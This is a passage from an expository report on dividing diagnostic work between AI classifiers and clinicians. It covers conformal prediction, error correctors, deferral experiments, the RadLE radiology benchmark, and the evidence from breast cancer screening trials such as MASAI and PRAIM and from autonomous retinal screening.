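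The loss fell on the common class, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do in multiple-choice tests. The evidence for this is exploratory. Radiologists know that most screening images are normal, so they may not share the expectation, but they could still misjudge the mix that a new router sends them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed.

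### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even when a classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. Instead of one answer it gives a set of possible answers, and the hospital chooses how often the set may leave out the truth. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe the usual construction. It starts with a calibration set of l labelled cases that the classifier did not learn from:

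1. For each calibration case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (l + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. Call this score q.
3. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 5%, q is the 950th score. Suppose it equals 0.9. If the classifier gives a new patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 5% of another lung disease, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. A hospital could let the classifier decide the case if the set has one label and defer it to a person if the set has several.

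The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of cases, as long as new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. It can fail with a new scanner or a different kind of patient.

Like overall accuracy, the guarantee is an average over all patients. In the earlier screening example, a set that always contained only "healthy" would easily meet a 95% target and miss every cancer. A hospital could calibrate on cancers alone to get a guarantee about missed cancers. With α = 5%, it would need at least 19 cancers to exclude anything, and far more for a dependable result.

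The guarantee also does not apply to the cases that the classifier decides alone, which are those where the set has one label. In a two-class task, a set with both labels always contains the true one, so every failure is in a one-label set. If 5% of 1,000 sets fail, there are 50 errors. The classifier is then wrong in 6.3% of the cases it decides if 800 sets have one label, and in 25% if only 200 do.

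The average is also over possible calibration sets, and a particular hospital may by chance have an unrepresentative one. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, the true rate at one hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%.

Some systems make the person choose from the set, so nobody has to judge when to trust the machine, but the person cannot be right if the set omits the correct answer. Paat and Shen extend this design to several experts and use each expert's past pattern of errors to choose who should answer. In simulations with people's real answers to everyday photographs, their method did better than choosing experts at random.

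### Error correctors

An error corrector learns to reject a classifier's wrong outputs without changing the classifier. In *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) build one for each label the classifier can give. For the label "healthy", they would take cases with known answers that the classifier had called healthy and separate the correct outputs from the errors. A formula turns the classifier's internal values for each case into a single number, which should be lower for errors. They would set a cutoff so that a chosen share Δ of the known errors fall at or below it, and the corrector would then reject every future "healthy" output whose number is at or below that cutoff.

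With m known errors, the probability that the corrector rejects a new wrong output is at least

ρ(Δ, m) = the largest value of (Δ − ε) × (1 − 2e^(−2mε²)) for ε between 0 and Δ

The ε allows for differences between the known errors and the full population of errors. With Δ = 95%, the guarantee is about 78% for 100 known errors, 89% for 1,000 and 93% for 10,000. A second bound gives the minimum probability that the corrector accepts a correct output. A hospital needs both bounds, because a corrector that rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every correct output.

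The bounds hold for any distribution of cases, but future cases must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The designers must also choose the classifier, its internal values and the formula without using the data that set the cutoff. In cancer screening, it is hard to collect enough known errors. The classifier in the screening example misses 5 cancers per 10,000 people, so collecting 100 misses would require screening 200,000 people and following them up reliably.

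Tyukin and colleagues tested their correctors, which accept or reject a classifier's outputs, on photographs of broken Roman pottery. The classifier alone identified about 42% of the 887 test pieces correctly. The correctors accepted 157 of its outputs, of which 108 (69%) were right, and rejected the other 730. They caught about nine in ten errors but also rejected about seven in ten correct answers, leaving most of the pieces to an expert.

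For two of the five pottery types, the correctors accepted more errors than the theoretical limit. Those types had only 12 and 15 errors in the test, so chance may explain the excess. But the researchers also broke one of the theorem's conditions. They had too few labelled pieces, so they chose the formula using the same data that set the cutoff.

### When the machine declines to answer

Calculations of what deferral can achieve usually assume that a person who receives a deferred case answers as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had each contributed to patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the AI's predictions or, under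 selective prediction, only the reliable ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others.

The table covers 28 predictions on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms among those without the condition | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Misses among those with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

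Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease than they did without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which Jabbour and colleagues describe as an 18% increase, but this rise could be due to chance. The 35% relative increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

A change that barely affects overall accuracy can therefore be costly. Among 100 patients, half of whom have the condition, the observed rates would mean 3.5 more misses and 3 fewer false alarms. If a miss costs the hospital 100 units and a false alarm costs 1, its total cost would rise by 347 units.

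When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the condition was absent. Everyone in the selective prediction group had to correctly answer a question checking that they understood it was not such a sign, but Jabbour and colleagues cannot be sure that they all understood. Conditions for which the AI showed a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction, so they may have reasoned differently about them.

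Every clinician in the experiment worked without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the differences. The cases were written summaries, and no patient was at risk. The researchers also chose by hand which predictions to hide. A real algorithm would probably find fewer of the harmful ones, so the experiment may overstate how much accuracy would recover.

### Models that do not know when to stop

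In July 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0, a test of whether general AI models can tell when to leave a radiology case to a person. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists each responded to 200 cases with either a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

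The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Many models gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case.

This scoring rule is lenient by the standards of Chow's rule. A confident answer gains points on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, but a hospital would usually require far more certainty before letting a machine decide alone. A model that loses points even under this lenient rule is a poor choice for deciding when to defer to a person.

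Accuracy has improved faster than the ability to judge which cases to hand over. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported scores on the first version of the test of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The Decoder reports that on RadLE 2.0 the most accurate models nearly matched the radiologists in the share of correct diagnoses. Gemini 3 Pro had the most correct answers, but Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing over cases.

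The results do not carry over directly to a classifier built for one task such as mammography. RadLE uses unusually complex cases, and the lab has announced a full paper but not yet published it. Training can reduce overconfidence. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. The method reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual performance from 0.31 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, with reports of similar quality. Calibration was worse for single sentences than for whole reports, but doctors need it for single sentences to know what to check.

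### How many cases readers can take

The best division of cases may require more readers than a hospital has. The hospital must then defer only the cases where a reader helps most, which has the same effect as raising the cost of a reading. In the cancer example with the radiologist who misses 20% of cancers, a reading cost 0.1 units, and deferral was the best choice for patients with a risk between 0.15% and 4.2%. If readers are so scarce that the effective cost is 0.5 units, the range narrows to between 0.65% and 2.3%. The classifier then clears patients with a risk of 0.5% and flags those with a risk of 3%, all of whom would have gone to a reader at the original cost. Above 0.77 units, deferral is not worthwhile for any patient.

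Counting deferred cases can overstate the time saved. If a router defers 38% of cases to human readers and each takes one and a half times as long as an average case, the readers still need 57% of their former time.

Readers also need spare time, because cases do not arrive evenly. In a standard model of a queue with one reader, random arrivals and random reading times, the average number of cases waiting or being read is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reader is busy. The average is 4 cases at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A router that sends a reader, on average, as many cases as they can read will therefore cause long delays.

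A threshold that suits the readers' capacity one month may overload them the next. If a clinic sent its readers every image above the threshold used in the Swiss mammography study, replacing its Philips machine with a Siemens one would give them almost five times as many cases.

The hospital also needs a rule for deferred cases when no reader is free. Holding them until one is available may keep a patient with an urgent condition waiting, but letting the classifier decide them means using it on the cases where the router predicted a person would do better.

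## Breast cancer screening with AI

Sánchez finds that, among tasks in which a classifier flags findings in images, breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit. Both have been tested in randomised trials. Breast screening is the more useful example for designers because programmes have tried the classifier in several roles and on hundreds of thousands of women.

### Double reading and interval cancers

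European guidelines recommend double reading of screening mammograms, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). Two radiologists read each examination without knowing each other's opinion. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman receives a normal result. If either does, a consensus discussion decides whether to recall her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. This discussion, which is meant to remove false alarms, involves two radiologists in Sweden and at least three in Germany.

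Double reading is labor-intensive. In the Swedish trial described below, radiologists using double reading made about 420 readings for every cancer they found.

Screening still misses many cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round, usually because the woman has noticed a symptom. Women with normal results have no further tests, so interval cancers are a programme's main evidence of what it missed, and it counts them as misses when calculating its sensitivity. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, by this kind of count, the German programme found 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

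Only some interval cancers are visible but overlooked at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Even 31% may be too high, since a radiologist who knows that a cancer followed will look harder for it. Better reading could therefore prevent some interval cancers but probably not most, unless a classifier can use signs that people cannot see.

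### Three positions for the classifier

Screening programmes have tried the classifier in three of the roles described earlier: independent reader, sorter and adviser.

An AI system can replace one of the two radiologists as an independent reader. This halves the number of initial human readings but causes more disagreements that need arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this on 275,900 past cases from two countries. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, and the human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%. Both ends of that range can be calculated from the arbitration rates. If an arbitration takes as much work as one reading, each case needs the equivalent of 1.123 human readings instead of 2.033, a saving of 44.8%, and if it takes as much work as four readings, the saving is 30.0%.

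Using a classifier to advise radiologists does not by itself reduce the number of readings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an experiment in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79% with a classifier's help, while reading time hardly changed.

A sorter can save the most work because nearly all screening mammograms are normal, but a cancer with a low score may get less human attention than it would have before.

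### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, combined sorting with advice. In January 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

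1. A woman had her mammogram at one of four sites in south-west Sweden. Software in the image archive then assigned the examination at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading.
2. In the AI arm, a commercial system called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would fall into each score group.
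3. One radiologist read examinations in groups 1 to 9, and two read those in group 10. The riskiest 1% carried an extra label.
4. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, in the worklist and on the image monitor. For groups 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious regions, each with its own score, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading.
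5. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. The instructions were to recall women with the extra label unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Of the 106,106 women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, 172 declined to take part, leaving 105,934 to randomise. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's list to read, so the same people worked in both arms and differences in their skill should have largely cancelled out.

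In January 2026, after two years of follow-up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures and with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
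|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the reduction in reading came from sorting the examinations into groups. The system put 7.2% of examinations in group 10 instead of the intended 10%, so more than 90% were first read by only one radiologist.

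The gain in detection seemed to grow during the trial. Sánchez cites an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system and came to trust it more. Learning could explain the rise in the AI arm but not the fall in the other arm, so chance probably played a part.

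### What non-inferiority means

The trial mainly tested whether the interval cancer rate would stay acceptable with so much less reading. Researchers test this with a non-inferiority design. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest worsening they would tolerate in return for the new method's other advantages. The method counts as non-inferior if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse than the margin.

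MASAI's non-inferiority margin was 20%. An increase of that size over the double-reading arm's rate would mean 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times that in the double-reading arm, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit is below 1.20, AI-supported reading narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion.

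The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the same confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. To demonstrate superiority, the whole interval would have to lie below 1. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reproduces press text that nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as established. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), however, quotes Gommers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%, a trial would need about 1.1 million women.

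The AI arm had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences only as descriptions, and the three groups overlap, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

### One country and one vendor

MASAI used one model of GE machine to take all its mammograms and one version of one company's software to score them. Swedish radiologists also recall few women, about 2% in this trial compared with nearly 4% in the German study described below. Hernström and colleagues could not compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity.

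The make of mammography machine strongly affected scores in the Swiss and Swedish comparisons described earlier, and a similar problem arose in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low partly because follow-up lasted 39 months. When the researchers then ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold. A programme that used MASAI's cutoffs with other machines might send far too many or far too few women to double reading.

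### ScreenTrustCAD and the independent reader

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, published as *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier as an independent reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three readings was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's scores and marks in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

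Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of first readers would have brought to light.

| First readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

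Dembrower and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at a 15% loss of detected cancers, based on the difference in sensitivity between the least and most sensitive quarters of radiologists. Every combination met this margin easily.

The AI alone flagged 19 of the 269 cancers, and radiologists alone flagged 23, so each caught some that the other missed. The study counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram, which leaves out those that all three missed. It therefore cannot give a sensitivity or an interval cancer rate.

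"AI alone" describes only the first step, since two radiologists still discussed every case that the AI flagged. The same discussions informed the result for two radiologists, so that comparison also involved AI. Each radiologist also knew that a colleague would read the same images, and a radiologist paired only with AI might read differently.

### PRAIM and the safety net

The largest study, PRAIM, took place in Germany, where 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened more than 460,000 women between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The software came from the company Vara, where some of the researchers worked. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it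 provided a safety net. Only if the radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious did the software display an alert, mark the suspicious region and prompt the radiologist to reconsider. It provided neither tags nor alerts for the remaining examinations.

This resembles the deferral systems described earlier, such as CoDoC, except that in PRAIM radiologists still read every image.

The safety net covered 3,959 examinations in the AI group. In 1,726 of these, the radiologist had already seen something suspicious, so no alert was needed. The other 2,233 produced alerts, of which radiologists accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have flagged some of them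 anyway. Only follow-up can show how many of the rejected alerts were also right.

Overall, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These are statistical estimates, because PRAIM did not randomise anyone. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer, and an examination joined the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations quickly in the AI software and then opened the rest in their usual viewer, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They weighted the examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and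 AI predictions.

The weighting made a large difference. In the raw data, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. The results held up under several other methods of adjustment, but no method can correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing the software. PRAIM's strength is its range of sites and its five makes of mammography machine. It is better as support for MASAI's finding on detection than as stand-alone evidence.

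### Trials that go further

PRAIM's researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. In the AI group, 1,905 women with this tag were recalled. Automatic clearance would have missed the 20 who had cancer and spared the other 1,885 a false alarm. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discusses a similar calculation from Norway, based on 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Sending radiologists only the high-risk examinations could reduce their reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

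A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this approach in a prospective study of 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists did not read the examinations that the AI classified as low-risk, about two-thirds of the total. Workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026). Cancer detection rose by 15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%), from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and the strategy failed its non-inferiority test for recalls. Both increases came from two-dimensional mammograms, while detection and recall stayed stable with tomosynthesis.

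A higher detection rate does not prove that it was safe to leave some examinations unread. Radiologists could find more cancers in the examinations they read while cancers in the unread ones go undetected. Those missed cancers would be found only between screening rounds, as interval cancers, or at the next round.

The British GEMINI study took the opposite approach and added the classifier to a complete human procedure. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists or other trained readers judged each case, and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the case, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks on the screen. This arrangement can only add recalls, so it protects against cancers the first readers miss but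 adds work.

The evidence for using AI only as an adviser is weaker. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists both had AI support. On two-dimensional mammograms, the detection rate was 8.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, and the recall rate rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The radiologists' reading workload did not fall, and the differences from earlier years could also reflect changes other than the AI.

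### How sorting changes the reader

A sorter also changes what radiologists expect to see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested this with 758 old mammograms from a Stockholm hospital. Half the women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists carried out double reading and consensus discussions without AI, then repeated them with AI at least six weeks later. Nobody told them how many cancers to expect. The researchers compared the results with the hospital radiologists' original decisions on the same images, made during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

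| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, first flag only | 69% | 96% |

The images were the same, but the study radiologists found many more of the cancers and raised far more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the study and unconsciously lowered their threshold for suspicion. In a screening population with 0.5% prevalence, the same change would mean about 10 more cancers found and about 3,100 more false alarms per 10,000 women.

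When the radiologists saw the AI's output, their results moved towards the AI's operating point, which an earlier study had set to match radiologists in ordinary screening. They changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal, and in 57 of these the woman had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the reader's threshold shifts towards the AI's, so misses rise as false alarms fall, or the reverse. In the second, the reader tends to follow the AI's mistakes, which adds both misses and false alarms. They regard only the second kind as always harmful.

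The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in practice. The radiologists in the study were not the original readers, had no earlier images or patient histories, and knew that their readings would not affect any woman's care. Half the cases on their list were cancers, which would not happen in a screening programme. The session with AI always came second, so experience of the first may have influenced it.

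MASAI's designers wanted some of this effect, which Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know an examination is high-risk and raise fewer false alarms when they know it is low-risk. Cancer rates probably differed greatly between the two lists. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same share applied in MASAI, screening found cancer in about one in 13 women in group 10 and one in 1,100 of the others.

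A radiologist can reasonably recall a woman on weaker evidence when her risk is higher to begin with. But the risk score and the radiologist's impression come from the same image, so a radiologist who treats them as independent (correlation neglect) could give that evidence too much weight.

### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Finding more cancers helps women only if treatment comes early enough to change the outcome. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy that she did not need, and neither she nor her doctor can know that. The worry is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began and may never do so.

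In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm than in the control arm, 53 of them invasive and 23 in situ. Among the ductal in situ cancers, the AI arm had 12 more high-grade and 9 more intermediate-grade cases, but no more low-grade ones. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the system found clinically important disease. They also point to the larger number of triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI arm (16, against 6 in the control arm). But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive under the microscope.

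The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) interprets the extra cancers, most of them small, invasive and without spread to the lymph nodes, as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Dangerous cancers detected early would be small with clear lymph nodes, but so would overdiagnosed invasive cancers.

Randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of women with cancer. Yet over two years doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm (338 at screening and 82 later) and 355 in the other arm, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. If all 76 additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI arm should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. The remaining 65 or so must be cancers that would have appeared later, cancers that would never have appeared,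 or chance differences between the arms.

Every additional cancer found at screening also raises sensitivity, whether or not it would ever have harmed the woman. Without those 65 cancers, the AI arm's sensitivity would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, instead of 80.5%. Sensitivity alone doesn't measure how much women benefited, but 77% is not a more accurate figure, because some of the 65 may well be valuable early diagnoses.

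The question is more pressing in PRAIM, because in situ cancers made up 0.6 of the estimated one additional cancer per 1,000 women. The in situ rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The invasive rate rose from 4.8 to 5.2, but that increase could be due to chance.

Later screening rounds could help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the number of cancers diagnosed in the double-reading arm should catch up over the following rounds, but if AI finds harmless cancers, the gap should persist. That comparison will be hard to make if both groups now receive AI-supported screening, which Lund University reports many Swedish regions have already started introducing.

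None of these studies has shown an effect on deaths from breast cancer. Older trials established that mammography reduces these deaths, but each further increase in detection does not necessarily do the same. The rate of interval cancers is a sensible substitute for deaths as an outcome measure because these cancers tend to be aggressive. MASAI found a small difference in that rate, which chance could explain.

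### Protection from automation bias

The screening systems withheld at least part of the classifier's output until a person had formed a judgment, unlike the system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. ScreenTrustCAD's first readers never saw the AI's result, and neither did the three ordinary readers in GEMINI. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had called an examination unsuspicious. In MASAI, readers saw the risk score throughout and were instructed to keep the AI's marks hidden until the end of the reading.

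There is some evidence that radiologists still used their own judgment when the AI flagged a case. In MASAI they recalled only 38.9% of the women labeled extra-high-risk, despite being instructed to recall all but obvious false alarms. In PRAIM they rejected just over half the alerts. Overriding the AI reduced unnecessary recalls, but it was a mistake whenever the woman did have cancer.

The designs offer less protection when the classifier flags nothing. In MASAI, radiologists knew an examination had a low-risk score before they looked at it, and in most cases no second radiologist would check the image. Taib and colleagues found that sensitivity fell most on cancers their system had failed to mark. PRAIM's "normal" tag was also visible before the reading, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. Eisemann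 and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias.

PRAIM's published counts suggest that radiologists who saw the software's "normal" tag may have overlooked about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted its alerts. The software assessed all examinations, including those that radiologists read without it. Among those it classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. But the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and it may not reflect missed cancers. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination may have switched to the old viewer to study it, which could have moved the cancer into the control group.

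The AI arm of MASAI had fewer invasive lobular cancers than the other arm (31 versus 40), which raises a similar question. These tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which these cancers did not tend to receive low scores.

Because MASAI was a randomised trial of a whole screening system, it shows that any harm from automation bias did not outweigh the benefits in detection, but it cannot show that the bias was absent or which feature limited it. The trial did not run the AI on the mammograms in the double-reading arm. Doing so now would show how many low-scoring cancers each arm found at screening, but a lower number in the AI arm could result from the missing second reader as much as from trust in the score. Separating these causes would require a trial that keeps the number of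 readers fixed and randomises whether the radiologist sees the score.

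## Retinal screening without a specialist, and police face recognition

In most of the breast screening studies, a radiologist still looked at every image, and in all of them radiologists decided which women to recall. In autonomous retinal screening, software reads a photograph of the eye and gives a result that no doctor reviews. Police face recognition keeps a human reviewer, but the reviewer often has no evidence except the two faces that the software has already compared.

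### Screening the retina without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina. It affects a third of people with diabetes, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). Systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss, but ophthalmologists are scarce. An autonomous system lets the staff of a primary care office take the photographs and get a result on the spot. Four features keep its errors tolerable:

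- The task is narrow. The system reports whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, from photographs taken with a specified camera.
- Software checks the quality of each photograph and rejects those it cannot grade.
- The threshold favours referral, because a miss can cost a patient's sight and a false alarm costs a visit to a specialist. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, one model described in *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* found 97.5% and 96.1% of cases in two sets of photographs, with specificities of 93.4% and 93.9%.
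- A specialist examines every patient whom the system refers, so nobody starts treatment on the software's word alone.

The last feature protects only the patients the system refers. A patient it wrongly clears sees no specialist and has to wait for the next routine screening.

### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, and a reading centre graded them. The graders had more information than the system, so they could find disease that the system's own photographs didn't show.

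The system's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), against a target of 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the target, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%. The system could grade the images of 96.1% of patients. Based on these results, the US regulator authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any medical specialty.

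In the trial, 23.8% of patients had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, among 1,000 patients, the system would refer about 208 of the 238 with the disease and clear the other 30. It would also refer about 71 healthy patients. Three in four referrals would be correct, compared with one in ten flags in the earlier screening example, so the specialists who see these patients have little reason to develop alarm fatigue.

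The result applies to one desktop camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study, funded by the manufacturer and run at eight US primary care sites, for a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. A hospital that changed the camera without such a study would be using the classifier on images that differ from those it was tested on, without having measured how the difference affects its error rates.

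Autonomous screening can also increase the number of patients who are examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. If only half the patients referred to an eye clinic went, even a perfect specialist would find only half the disease, while a system that examined everyone and missed 13% of cases would find 87%.

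According to the same review, one drawback of having no clinician check the output is that the system gets no continual feedback. A radiologist who overrules a classifier leaves a record of the disagreement, but when a screening system wrongly clears a retina, there is no record of the error until someone examines the patient again.

### Photographs that the system cannot grade

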